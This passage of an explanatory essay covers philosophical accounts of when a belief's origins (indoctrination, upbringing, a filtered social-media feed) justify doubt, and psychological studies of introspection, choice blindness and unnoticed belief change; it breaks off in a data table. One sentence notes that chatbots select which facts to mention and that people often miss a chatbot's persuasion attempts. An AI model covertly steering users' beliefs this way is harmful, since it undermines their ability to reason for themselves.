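Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, argues that whether Cohen should worry depends on details missing from Cohen's story. Both universities might teach the same standards of reasoning, but their students might defer too much to the local experts. Harvard students would then accept arguments from W. V. Quine that are flawed by the students' own standards, and Oxford students would do the same with P. F. Strawson. In that case Cohen should become less confident.

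Elga compares him to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, or oxygen deprivation. Hypoxia damages judgment without warning and can even make a pilot feel more confident. She should doubt her calculation even if she did it perfectly.

Alternatively, the universities may teach different standards, which their students apply without error. In that case, Elga thinks Cohen has no special reason for doubt. Cohen may feel uneasy, because at least one set of standards must be wrong and he has no independent reason to think his is right. But anyone with a coherent set of beliefs could have that worry. Learning about the influence of graduate school makes the worry more vivid but no stronger.

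Elga defends this with the story of Jill, whose parents tossed a coin to decide whether to give her a treatment that made arguments for God seem more persuasive or one that did the opposite. If it were never reasonable to keep a judgment that one knew a coin toss had determined, no reasonable person could ever learn that a coin toss had determined her judgments. Yet Jill could easily learn this, for instance by watching a video of the toss. The argument relies on the stipulation that the treatment also controls what Jill concludes after she takes the treatment into account. Otherwise, she could accept that the toss had shaped her view and suspend judgment about God. Anna could respond that way, because her feed has no such control over her.

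Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, reaches a similar conclusion by way of permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational conclusion. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, for example, and it may be that none of them is irrational. Schoenfield compares two rules. Both ask a person to set aside her reasoning about a question and consider how likely she was to go wrong on it:

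- Under the first rule, she should lose confidence if there was a significant chance that her belief would be irrational.
- Under the second, she should lose confidence if there was a significant chance that it would be false.

The rules give different results for a woman who was raised in a religious community and would have become an atheist elsewhere on the same evidence. If theism and atheism are both rational responses to that evidence, she can keep her faith under the first rule but not under the second. Schoenfield rejects the second rule as too broad, because it would also require a perfectly rational man, alone in a cave and influenced by nobody, to give up his belief in God once he recognised that atheism was equally rational. Someone who doubts permissivism could accept that result and say that the man should suspend judgment too.

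Schoenfield is less sure that Cohen can keep his belief, because Cohen formed it as an adult and it may conflict with standards he already had. Beliefs from early childhood are less likely to conflict with a person's other views, because those views formed around them. Consistency with one's own standards is therefore a poor test for indoctrination, since a thorough programme that started early would produce it.

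### Beliefs formed independently of the truth

A later paper starts from truth instead of rationality. For Schoenfield (2023), in *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily*, a person regards a belief as arbitrarily formed if she thinks she was just as likely to form it whether or not it was true:

Pr(I come to believe P | P is true) = Pr(I come to believe P | P is false)

In one of Schoenfield's examples, one coin toss determines whether a wall is red or blue, and a second determines which colour it appears to be. Someone who knew this in advance would rather stay 50% confident that the wall is red than trust her eyes. The reason isn't obvious, since trusting them would give her an even chance of a true belief.

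The answer depends on how she values accuracy. One common measure sets the penalty for inaccuracy by squaring the gap between her confidence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Staying at 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 whatever the colour. Moving to 0.8 or 0.2 according to the second coin gives a penalty of 0.04 half the time and 0.64 the other half, averaging 0.34. If the penalty were simply the size of the gap, both policies would average 0.5 and she would have no reason to prefer either. Schoenfield favours measures that penalise following the coin, partly because they suit the role beliefs play in guiding action.

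Schoenfield contrasts this approach with views on which someone who in fact got things right may rationally keep her belief, and cites Amia Srinivasan's work among the discussions of such views. Srinivasan calls the worry that a belief's origins will discredit it "genealogical anxiety". The views Schoenfield describes may be correct about what rationality requires, but they can't help someone with this anxiety, because she doubts whether she got things right.

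### Independent reasons for doubt

Vavova's own proposal covers any evidence of error, including disagreement and facts about a belief's origin. Vavova imagines an experiment in which people watch a short video and then read data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the evidence for pet therapy overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. The researchers then email her to say that half the videos contained subliminal cues, and that everyone who saw the cues interpreted the data as the cues inclined them to. They can't tell her which video she saw.

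She can't reasonably argue that she must have seen the harmless video because the therapy plainly works. Under Vavova's principle, the more good independent reason someone has to think she is mistaken about something, the more she must revise her confidence in it, as far as she can. "Mistaken" here includes being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as being wrong. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments and evidence for it.

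By this principle, the real Cohen should have become less confident. Even after his years at Oxford, he thought that Harvard would have trained him equally well. One group of students had to be wrong, and his only reason to think it was the Harvard group was his own view of the disputed distinction. If he had known that Quine was so charismatic that Harvard students followed him uncritically, while A. J. Ayer bored everyone at Oxford, he would have had a reason to trust his own training that didn't depend on that view.

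The principle gives no formula for how much to revise, which depends on how likely it is that the influence affected the person, how strongly, and in which direction. Anna knows that her feed filled with posts about landlords leaving the market, but not how much they influenced her. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant factor is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief, and argues that the person then has a reason to look into the worry. Anna's case is plausibly one of these.

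### Indoctrination as evidence of falsehood

DiPaolo and Simpson think the other accounts overlook what many people mean by an origin challenge. They describe Ernest, a minister in New York in the 1880s who preaches against votes for women. A radical aunt once interested him in the feminist writer Margaret Fuller, but his seminary teachers chastised him and he dropped Fuller's ideas. His aunt now tells him that he opposes women's suffrage only because he was "raised to accept the naturalness of the patriarchy". Her complaint is that his teachers trained him to hold this view, which goes beyond pointing out that other people disagree.

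They list five practices typical of indoctrination:

- discouraging critical questions
- presenting belief as a matter of loyalty to a group
- teaching students to trust those who share the belief and distrust those who don't
- attaching pride to accepting it and shame or fear to rejecting it
- repeating it far more than learning requires

Indoctrination comes in degrees, and a school that relies heavily on these practices does more of it. A parent who sternly forbids a toddler to touch the stove isn't indoctrinating her, because the child can't yet understand the reasons and the order won't stop her from learning to reason later.

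DiPaolo and Simpson's central claim is that indoctrination is "anti-reliable", meaning it produces more false beliefs than true ones. They think everyone should accept this, whatever their own creed. For example, a Christian who thinks that most indoctrination instils Judaism, Islam or atheism must think that most indoctrination instils falsehoods. In a shorter essay, *The Origin of Belief*, they add that it is irrational to assume that one was lucky enough to get true beliefs from a method that usually produces false ones.

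They compare indoctrination to a satirical newspaper. In their example, a reader sees a headline stating that Hillary Clinton spent $2 billion on advertising in the first month of her campaign, and becomes 90% confident that it is true. When she learns that the headline came from *The Onion*, she should think the claim is probably false, rather than merely disregard the headline.

How well this comparison works depends on how many rival doctrines there are. If ten incompatible creeds each indoctrinate the same number of children, at least nine children in ten learn a creed that is at least partly false. But if two parties indoctrinate equal numbers of people on a yes-or-no question, half get the right answer. Indoctrination is then uninformative rather than anti-reliable, and someone who discovers it in her past should go back to whatever her other evidence supports, without leaning toward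 the opposite view. DiPaolo and Simpson allow for this, saying that beliefs from a merely unreliable method also need revising, though typically less.

A believer might reply that her church's teaching is the exception. She can't support this by appealing to the doctrines the church taught her, because members of every other creed could do the same with theirs. So the argument from indoctrination needs something like Vavova's independence requirement, even though DiPaolo and Simpson think Vavova's account is too general.

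### Telling people to reason again

DiPaolo and Simpson also object that accounts based on disagreement or personal standards make origin challenges redundant. On those accounts, a devout Christian who hears that she only believes because of her upbringing should check whether well-qualified people disagree with her, or whether she has met her own standards. She will usually think she has already made both checks. If her upbringing taught her to think poorly of critics, she will also underrate their qualifications when she checks again.

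The objection is convincing as a point about advice but less so as a point about why origins matter, because the fact that would justify a person in changing her mind may not be the one that makes her notice she needs to. If Elga's pilot is short of oxygen, telling her to redo her sums is little use, but telling her to look at the altimeter is very useful, because the altitude doesn't depend on her arithmetic. Elga's account gives as much reason to look for such signs as DiPaolo and Simpson's does.

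DiPaolo and Simpson suggest investigating one's education as a historian or anthropologist might, for instance by questioning relatives and former teachers or spending time in unfamiliar communities. Earlier manipulation could distort this inquiry too. Ernest might describe his teachers' reprimands as guidance, and he may already distrust his aunt. DiPaolo and Simpson concede that "the most effective indoctrination covers its own tracks", and they claim only that looking into the past can reveal otherwise hidden reasons for doubt.

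That modest claim is plausible, because even if Ernest can't weigh the arguments about suffrage fairly, he may be able to answer correctly a plain question of fact, such as whether his teachers punished him for reading Fuller. DiPaolo and Simpson also cite the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who grew up in a racist community, left at eighteen and then realized that its worldview rested on false beliefs about natural differences between black and white people. His case only partly supports their claim, because leaving may also have given him new evidence about the people those beliefs concerned.

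### Doubt about everything

Everyone's beliefs depend partly on accidents of birth. John Stuart Mill, whom DiPaolo and Simpson quote, complained of zealots who never consider that the influences which made them Anglicans in London would have made them Buddhists or Confucians in Peking. If every such accident were a reason for doubt, we would have reason to doubt nearly all our beliefs.

White suspects that the demand for independent support would force a person to give up nearly all her beliefs. Under that demand, she may keep a belief only if something independent of her reasoning shows that she is reliable, and nothing independent could show that she isn't a brain in a vat. White concludes that people must sometimes be entitled to trust their reasoning without independent support.

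Vavova avoids the problem by requiring a person to revise a belief when she has independent reason to think she is unreliable, but not merely because she lacks independent reason to think she is reliable. If a friend remarks that everyone might be a brain in a vat, the person has no evidence that she is one, but she does have evidence if the friend confesses to having tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put her brain in a vat. Similarly, everyone has an upbringing, but only those who learn that theirs probably misled them must revise their beliefs. DiPaolo and Simpson add that their own argument mainly threatens religious, moral, political and philosophical beliefs, because people have no reason to blame indoctrination for countless everyday ones.

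Vavova imagines a version of Cohen for whom every other belief rests on the analytic-synthetic distinction. If he set it aside, he would have nothing left with which to judge his reliability, so the principle doesn't require him to revise. It also wouldn't require revision from a person whose whole outlook rests on what a sect taught her, although she seems to need the principle most. But few people are in that position. Even a sect member has beliefs that don't depend on the doctrine, such as beliefs about who spoke to her, when, and what happened to people who asked questions.

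### True evidence, wrong confidence

A feed can mislead someone without indoctrinating her or showing her anything false. Suppose Anna wants to know whether rent caps lead landlords to neglect repairs. There are twenty sound studies on the question, of which twelve find no neglect and eight find some. Her feed shows her only the eight. She reads them carefully, and everything she tells her friends about them is true.

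To work out how confident she should be, assume that she starts at 50%, that each study has a 60% chance of pointing the right way, and that the studies err independently. A study that finds neglect is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as probable if caps cause neglect as if they don't. This figure is its likelihood ratio. If Anna takes the eight studies for a fair sample, they multiply her odds by 1.5 eight times over:

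1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6

Odds of 25.6 to 1 amount to a confidence of about 96%. The twelve studies she hasn't seen each divide the odds by 1.5, so the full set of twenty gives:

1.5⁸ ÷ 1.5¹² = 1.5⁻⁴ ≈ 0.2

That is a confidence of about 16%. Anna is almost certain of something that the complete evidence makes improbable.

If she then learns how her feed selects studies, how far she should change her mind depends on what exactly she learns.

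| What Anna knows | Odds that caps cause neglect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| She has seen eight studies and takes them for a fair sample | 25.6 to 1 | 96% |
| The feed shows only studies that find neglect, and would have found eight to show her whatever the truth | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The feed shows every study that finds neglect, and twenty studies exist | 0.2 to 1 | 16% |

The second row would apply if there were hundreds of studies. A feed looking for eight that found neglect would almost certainly succeed whether or not caps cause neglect, so seeing them would give her no evidence either way. Her belief would be arbitrarily formed in Schoenfield's sense. In the third row, she can infer that the twelve studies she hasn't seen found no neglect. Real studies often share data and methods, so eight of them would rarely justify 96%, but the corrections would go in the same direction.

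Checking her reasons one by one would not have revealed the problem, because each is true. She also met her own standards until she learned the rule. After that, the same standards require her to stop treating a filtered sample as a fair one.

She should keep the eight studies, which are as sound as before, and look for the other twelve. Once she has read all twenty and weighed them fairly, she should arrive at 16% regardless of how the feed chose the first eight, because information about the source was a substitute for evidence she lacked. Reading more would help an indoctrinated person less, since they may have all the evidence and still misjudge it.

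### Origins that raise confidence

Learning how a feed selects posts can also make a belief more credible. If Anna discovered that her feed hid most studies that find neglect but still showed her eight, she should suspect that many more exist and become more confident. Vavova's principle allows for this, since revising "accordingly" can mean raising one's confidence as well as lowering it.

As with the baby called Owen, the cause of a belief that rests on ordinary memory can turn out to be a good ground for it. Anna may half-remember a figure for empty flats and assume that it came from an angry post. If she finds that she read it in a report from the national statistics office, she has a better reason to believe it than she thought.

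A source's interests can also count in its favour. Suppose the friend who argued against the rent cap is a tenant who would save money under it. People seldom argue against their own interests unless they are convinced, so his opposition is better evidence than the same arguments from a landlord. The figure he misremembered is still wrong, but he is less likely to have chosen his arguments to suit himself.

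Beliefs that go against a person's upbringing deserve more caution, because the upbringing may have caused them too. Vavova points out that a staunch atheist might have been less staunch if her parents had been less religious. Although she had to overcome their influence to reject what they taught her, she may not have had good reasons for doing so. Rebellion can cause a belief as easily as obedience can, and neither is evidence that the belief is true.

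Even learning that her belief has a good origin should make Anna more confident only if she hadn't already assumed it did. If she believed the chatbot's page of statistics because she assumed it came from careful research, finding out that it did gives her little reason to oppose the cap more strongly.

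## Can introspection reveal why a person believes something?

If someone asked Anna why she turned against the rent cap, she might say her friend convinced her that landlords would sell their flats. She could try to check this answer through introspection, which means finding out about one's own mind by attending to it. But people also confabulate, which means they sincerely give a reason that did not produce their choice or belief. *Stranger than Fiction* quotes a definition which adds that the person does not intend to deceive and answers when she could have said "I don't know". A confabulated answer would therefore seem as honest to Anna as a true one.

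### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked. Nisbett and Wilson had not planned to study position and weren't sure why it mattered, but they suggested that shoppers tend to look at everything before choosing, which favours the items they see last.

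In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Memorising that pair made them more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they missed the connection to their answers and almost never gave a pair as their reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

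People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact. So if Anna remembers a vivid post and feels sure it swayed her, she could be wrong too.

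Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked about the causes of their behaviour work out which causes would be plausible, and mistake this for introspection. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may only be repeating a common theory of why people enjoy parties, after checking that her worst enemies weren't there. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people should identify the real cause correctly when it is both noticeable and plausible, and outsiders who share their theories should be just as accurate.

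### Comparing participants with outsiders

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and said how each detail had affected each judgment. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what effect such details would have.

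For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were -0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is no evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess.

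That standard is reasonable, but the study applied it to group averages, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose half the readers liked the applicant more for spilling her coffee, half liked her less, and each reader knew how the spill had affected their opinion. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, and an outsider who guessed "no effect" would seem to know as much as the readers. Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of the job-applicant data with different statistics found that the readers had some access to what had influenced them.

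Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The reasons people gave may also have been partly right, since a student could name Tide both because of "ocean-moon" and because his mother used it.

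### Swapped photographs

The stocking study can't show which shoppers were wrong about their reasons, because some would have picked the rightmost pair anyway. Researchers can identify individuals who are wrong about their reasons by using choice blindness, the failure to notice when one is asked to defend a choice one didn't make. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research.

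*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes the first experiment. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers counted everyone who later said they had noticed. They did no better when the two faces looked very different.

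Some of the reasons participants gave fitted only the face they hadn't chosen, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had picked a blonde woman. Others fitted only the original face, so some participants were still describing their real choice. Raters who didn't know whether the faces had been swapped found the explanations equally emotional, detailed and certain in both cases.

Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people usually confabulate, even about choices they really made. The similarity between the two sets of explanations doesn't establish this, because a true explanation may sound like an invented one. But it means Anna can't use the detail or confidence of her explanation to tell whether she is confabulating.

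### Voters who defended the other side

People might pay closer attention to their politics than to strangers' faces. Before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013) asked people how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the left and right. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly stuck a sheet of altered answers over the real ones. Someone who wanted a higher petrol tax might then have to explain why she wanted a lower one.

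These participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. Those who made corrections said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected the researchers. The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of participants accepted a total that put them in the opposite political camp. Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 points toward that camp on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points in a group whose answers the researchers did not alter.

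The effect on voting did not appear in Argentina. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar study, run online before the 2015 presidential election. Participants failed to detect 55% of 4,848 altered answers, but only 5% changed their voting intention, against 3.9% of a control group, a difference that chance could explain. In a smaller face-to-face version, nobody switched candidates. Some participants said their feelings about the other party ruled out switching, and others said the questions had missed what they really cared about. A person can therefore defend a few opinions she never gave without changing her wider political loyalties.

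The Argentine participants were also less confident in altered answers, even when they didn't correct them. Rieznik and colleagues take this to mean that people detected the change unconsciously. But the altered online answers were always close to the middle of the scale, so people may have been less confident partly because the opinions looked lukewarm.

Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, studied what makes people notice that their answers have been altered. Their 118 participants corrected 58.4% of 347 altered political answers. Fifteen people accepted all their altered answers, and 27 corrected all of them. People were more likely to correct an altered answer when their original answer was further from the middle of the scale, and nothing else predicted correction. How important the issue was to them, how sure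 they were of their view, how interested they were in politics and how much they enjoyed hard thinking made no clear difference, though with so few participants the study could have missed smaller effects. Anna's rating of 35 is only 15 points from the middle, about half the average distance in this study, so she would be more likely than most to accept a reversed answer as her own.

The people who made corrections knew what they thought, since their new answers were on average within about nine points of the originals. But they were wrong about what had happened, saying in 37% of corrections that they had misunderstood something, in 34% that the equipment was at fault, and in 29% that they had changed their minds. Hardly anyone suspected the researchers. So people can report an opinion accurately and still give a false account of why their answer changed.

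### Arguing oneself into a view

Confabulated reasons can also change what a person thinks. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues showed 140 people four of their own answers to a political survey, two of which the researchers had reversed. All participants had to read out and confirm the answers, and half also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the reversed answers.

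When they rated the same issues again a few minutes later, and once more about a week later, both groups had moved toward the false answers. The shift was considerably larger in the group that had explained those answers. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, having to give reasons probably caused the extra shift. A second experiment with 232 people found the same pattern. In that experiment, people with better analytical skills corrected more of the false answers, but politically involved people did not.

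One explanation is that people infer their opinions partly from what they seem to have said. *Depolarizing American voters*, which found Democrats and Republicans equally susceptible to false feedback, favours this view. Strandberg suggested to Dolan (2018), in *Experimentally manipulated changes to political attitude can last over time*, that part of holding an attitude may be the ability to remember having stated it. False feedback can also distort that memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people later misreported 70% of the answers that had been altered without their noticing, compared with 19% of unaltered answers.

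This makes it risky for Anna to examine an opinion by asking herself for reasons. If she mistakes a view from her feed for her own and then thinks of reasons for it, she may come to hold it more firmly.

### Choosers who knew what mattered to them

The strongest recent evidence for introspection comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They argue that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s underestimated people's introspection because they assumed that everyone weighs every feature of their options. If someone simply picks the larger home, a researcher who assumes she weighed every feature will misjudge how she chose, and may then mark her accurate report as wrong. Morris and colleagues also object that earlier studies mostly used small groups of students and choices without real consequences.

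In their own studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options, such as homes to rent. A table described both homes on nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The simplest model of such a choice gives each home a value:

value = (weight of size × size) + (weight of kitchen × kitchen) + …

Suppose someone choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. If home A scores 1.0 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, its value is 0.75 + 0.04 = 0.79. If home B scores 0.4 and 0.9, its value is 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48, so she should choose A. One choice reveals little about her weights, but from 100 choices a computer can find the weights that best predict what she picks.

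The researchers also fitted models of three common shortcuts: relying on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute one considers, and noting which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Only 40% of participants used the full weighing method that earlier research had assumed.

After making their choices, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them and said whether they had used each shortcut. For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. A third study used real films instead of homes, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

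Of the 1,144 people across the studies, 723 made choices and 421 were observers. Each observer saw all of one chooser's choices, tried to work out that person's weights and shortcuts, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers' average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
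| Observers' average correlation | about 0.63 | no observers | about 0.32 |
| Choosers who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the choosers in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which makes a high score easy, but excluding these people lowered the averages only a little. Choosers were less accurate in describing how they had combined the attributes, though they still did much better than the 17% expected from guessing. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. Their average prediction was a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

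Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured predicted accuracy, including people's ratings of their own self-insight. Anna may be good at reporting her reasons, but her feeling that she is good at it is little evidence that she is.

### Observation or inference

The choosers beat the observers, and so met the standard Nisbett and Wilson had set. But they could have beaten them without observing their own thinking, by inferring their weights from facts the observers didn't have. Someone who lives in Manhattan, for example, might reason that she must care less than most people about the size of a home. She might also remember homes she had chosen before.

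Morris and colleagues think such inferences are unlikely to explain the whole difference. People with more experience of choosing homes or films should have had more to infer from, but they were no more accurate. Observers who resembled their chooser in traits such as age and background should have shared more of the chooser's theories, but they did no better than other observers. The researchers accept that this doesn't settle the question, and suggest using a subtle visual cue to change how people choose, in a way they couldn't have predicted, and then testing whether they can report the change.

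If Anna only wants an accurate account of her reasons, it may not matter whether she gets it by observation or by inference. The difference matters more if something unusual influenced her, because an inference depends on her theories about what influences people and will tend to miss causes those theories leave out.

### Influences in plain view

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues listed every attribute in a table, told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and later asked about each attribute by name. Nisbett and Wilson tested influences that shoppers had no reason to consider, such as where an item was placed on a table. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that people will be accurate about obvious and plausible influences, and the new results fit that prediction.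 They contradict only the further claim that outsiders will be equally accurate.

Participants in the newer studies could have reported all nine weights correctly and still missed an effect of position like the one in the stocking study. The researchers put the two homes in random order and didn't ask whether the order had mattered, so a participant could have slightly preferred whichever home was on the right without noticing it.

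*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by arguing that Nisbett and Wilson's followers looked for the wrong thing. It argues that introspection concerns the decision process, not the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might correctly report that she compared pairs of stockings and that the last pair seemed finest, without knowing that it seemed finest because it came last. This is a fair point about what introspection is, but it does little to reassure someone worried about manipulation, who wants to find the hidden cause.

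Choice blindness doesn't fit this division as neatly, because people could see the altered answers. They had an apparent record of their own opinion that differed from what they had thought minutes earlier, and they often trusted the record. In the study by Morris and colleagues, nobody tampered with the choices, so introspection and the record never conflicted.

Nisbett and Wilson list other influences that people are likely to miss, including the order in which things appear, contrast with whatever came just before, tone of voice, and small causes with large effects. *The Influence of Contextual Cues in Judgment Formation* found the same pattern in a realistic setting with people from varied backgrounds. Participants failed to identify even some cues they knew about and seemed to understand.

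### Evidence selected out of sight

A feed can use order and contrast, but it also decides which posts a person sees. Nisbett and Wilson note that people rarely mention things that didn't happen as reasons for their judgments, and Anna's not seeing certain posts is an example. Introspection is even less likely to reveal this influence than a position effect, because the position effect at least takes place in the shopper's mind, whereas Anna's feed chose the posts before they reached her.

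The model of choosing a home shows how this limits even perfect introspection. Suppose Anna cares about two things, the supply of flats and protecting poorer tenants from displacement, and gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. She rates the evidence on each from -1 (strongly against a cap) to +1 (strongly for it). If she saw a fair selection of evidence, she would rate it -0.5 on supply and +0.6 on displacement:

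(0.6 × -0.5) + (0.4 × 0.6) = -0.06

She would be almost neutral. Her feed shows her the most alarming posts about supply and very few about displaced tenants, so she rates the evidence -0.9 and +0.1:

(0.6 × -0.9) + (0.4 × 0.1) = -0.50

She is now firmly against the cap. Her weights are the same in both cases, so she could report them perfectly and learn nothing about what the feed did. She would also be right to say she opposes the cap mainly because of the supply of flats.

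Introspection can still help her decide where to look. If she knows that supply mattered most to her, she can ask where her evidence about supply came from and what it left out. But she will have to find the answers in her viewing history or other sources, because she never had that information in mind. The same applies when a chatbot picks which facts to mention. People also often fail to notice when a chatbot is trying to persuade them.

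### Training people to introspect

Some failures of introspection might come from not paying attention. In one experiment, many people who were busy with another task failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Morris (2025) suggests in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* that people miss events in their own minds in the same way, and could learn to notice them.

Morris gives the example of someone estimating how common homicide is. She may try to think of homicides, notice how easily examples come to mind, and base her estimate on that. If she attended to these steps, she might become aware that she was judging by ease of recall. Morris doesn't expect her to become aware of the lower-level processes that retrieve the memories. Nisbett and Wilson similarly accepted that their studies couldn't show what people might report if someone coached or interrupted them mid-judgment.

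According to Morris, plenty of evidence bears on the idea indirectly, but very little tests it directly. Much of the indirect evidence comes from therapy. Aaron Beck, a founder of cognitive therapy, wrote that his patients had thoughts they were only dimly aware of and didn't report until he directed their attention to them. These reports may be confabulated, because a patient who knows what kind of thought the therapist is looking for may supply one. A better test would train some people and not others, then compare both groups' reports with an independent measure, such as the fitted weights in the studies of homes and films.

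Training of this kind might help Anna notice that a claim feels true because she has seen it often, but it couldn't show her the posts her feed left out.

### The bias blind spot

Most people don't think they need such training, because they believe other people are the biased ones. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) found that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In one study, participants rated themselves above their peers and then read a description of this tendency. Most still insisted that their ratings were accurate.

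Pronin and Matthew Kugler later traced part of this to how people look for bias. People judge others by their behavior, but judge themselves by looking inward for signs of a biased motive. Since biases mostly work without leaving such signs, people find none and conclude that they are objective. People's greater access to their own thoughts doesn't explain the difference, because hearing another person's thoughts about whether she had been biased did little to convince observers that she hadn't been.

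Anna could make the same mistake about her feed. She might notice that a neighbour who shares angry posts all day has absorbed their point of view, then examine her own thoughts about housing, find them sensible, and conclude that her feed has not influenced her. If she judged herself by the same standard, she would look at what she had been reading.

*The impact of influences in a medical screening programme invitation* describes a trial that compared a neutral pamphlet with six that deliberately tried to steer readers' choices. Across the six, 67% of readers thought the pamphlet was only helping them make their own choice, compared with 72% for the neutral pamphlet. In this trial, sensing no steering was therefore very weak evidence that a reader had been given the neutral pamphlet. Readers who did sense steering were often wrong about where it was, and only 15% of the people who read a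 steering pamphlet both noticed the attempt and correctly located it.

Learning about the limits of introspection may reduce the bias blind spot. In one of Pronin and Kugler's experiments, people who had read about unconscious influences on judgment no longer claimed to be less biased than their peers. But the reading gave them no new way to find out which of their beliefs a bias had affected.

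## Do people notice that their views have changed?

In April, Anna tells her friend that she always had doubts about rent control. She means it, but in January she rated her support for it at 70 out of 100. If she believes she has held the same view all along, she has no reason to ask what changed it. Through introspection she can learn only what she thinks now, so to notice the change she would have to remember what she thought in January. Psychologists test how well people do this by recording their answers, trying to change their minds, and then asking what they said the first time.

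### Students who misremembered their side

The research goes back to two experiments from the early 1970s. In one, by Bem and McConnell (1970), people had to argue for a position they opposed. Their views moved toward that position, and they then recalled having held the new view before the experiment began.

Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked high school students about several social issues, including whether to bus children to other schools for racial integration. A couple of weeks later, students who agreed with each other about bussing met in small groups. In each group, someone working for the researchers argued strongly for the opposite view, and the students moved toward it. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, report that the students' memories of their original attitudes were closer to their new attitudes than to the original ones. Dean's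 *Our Secret Attitude Changes* adds that students who had favoured bussing remembered opposing it, and that students thought the discussion had only confirmed their existing views. A control group that took no part in the discussions recalled its earlier answers correctly.

Dean concludes from the control group that the other students' errors had nothing to do with forgetting. But a student whose view hasn't changed can give her old answer correctly without remembering it, by repeating her present one, so the control group may have forgotten just as much.

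### Reading about spanking

Wolfe and Williams measured how much people's memory of an earlier belief shifts when the belief changes. Early in a semester, psychology students rated the claim that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). The researchers invited only students who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. The first experiment had 128 participants and the second had 117.

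Between six and eleven weeks later, each student read about 1,900 words on research into spanking. The text argued for only one side, and the researchers chose at random whether it supported the student's view. The students then rated the claim again. The experimenter took away that rating sheet and asked them to circle the number they had chosen at the start of the semester.

The table gives the average scores for students who read a text arguing against their view. Wolfe and Williams reversed the believers' scores, so a low number always means a strong view and 5 means unsure.

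| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 2.23 | 2.18 |
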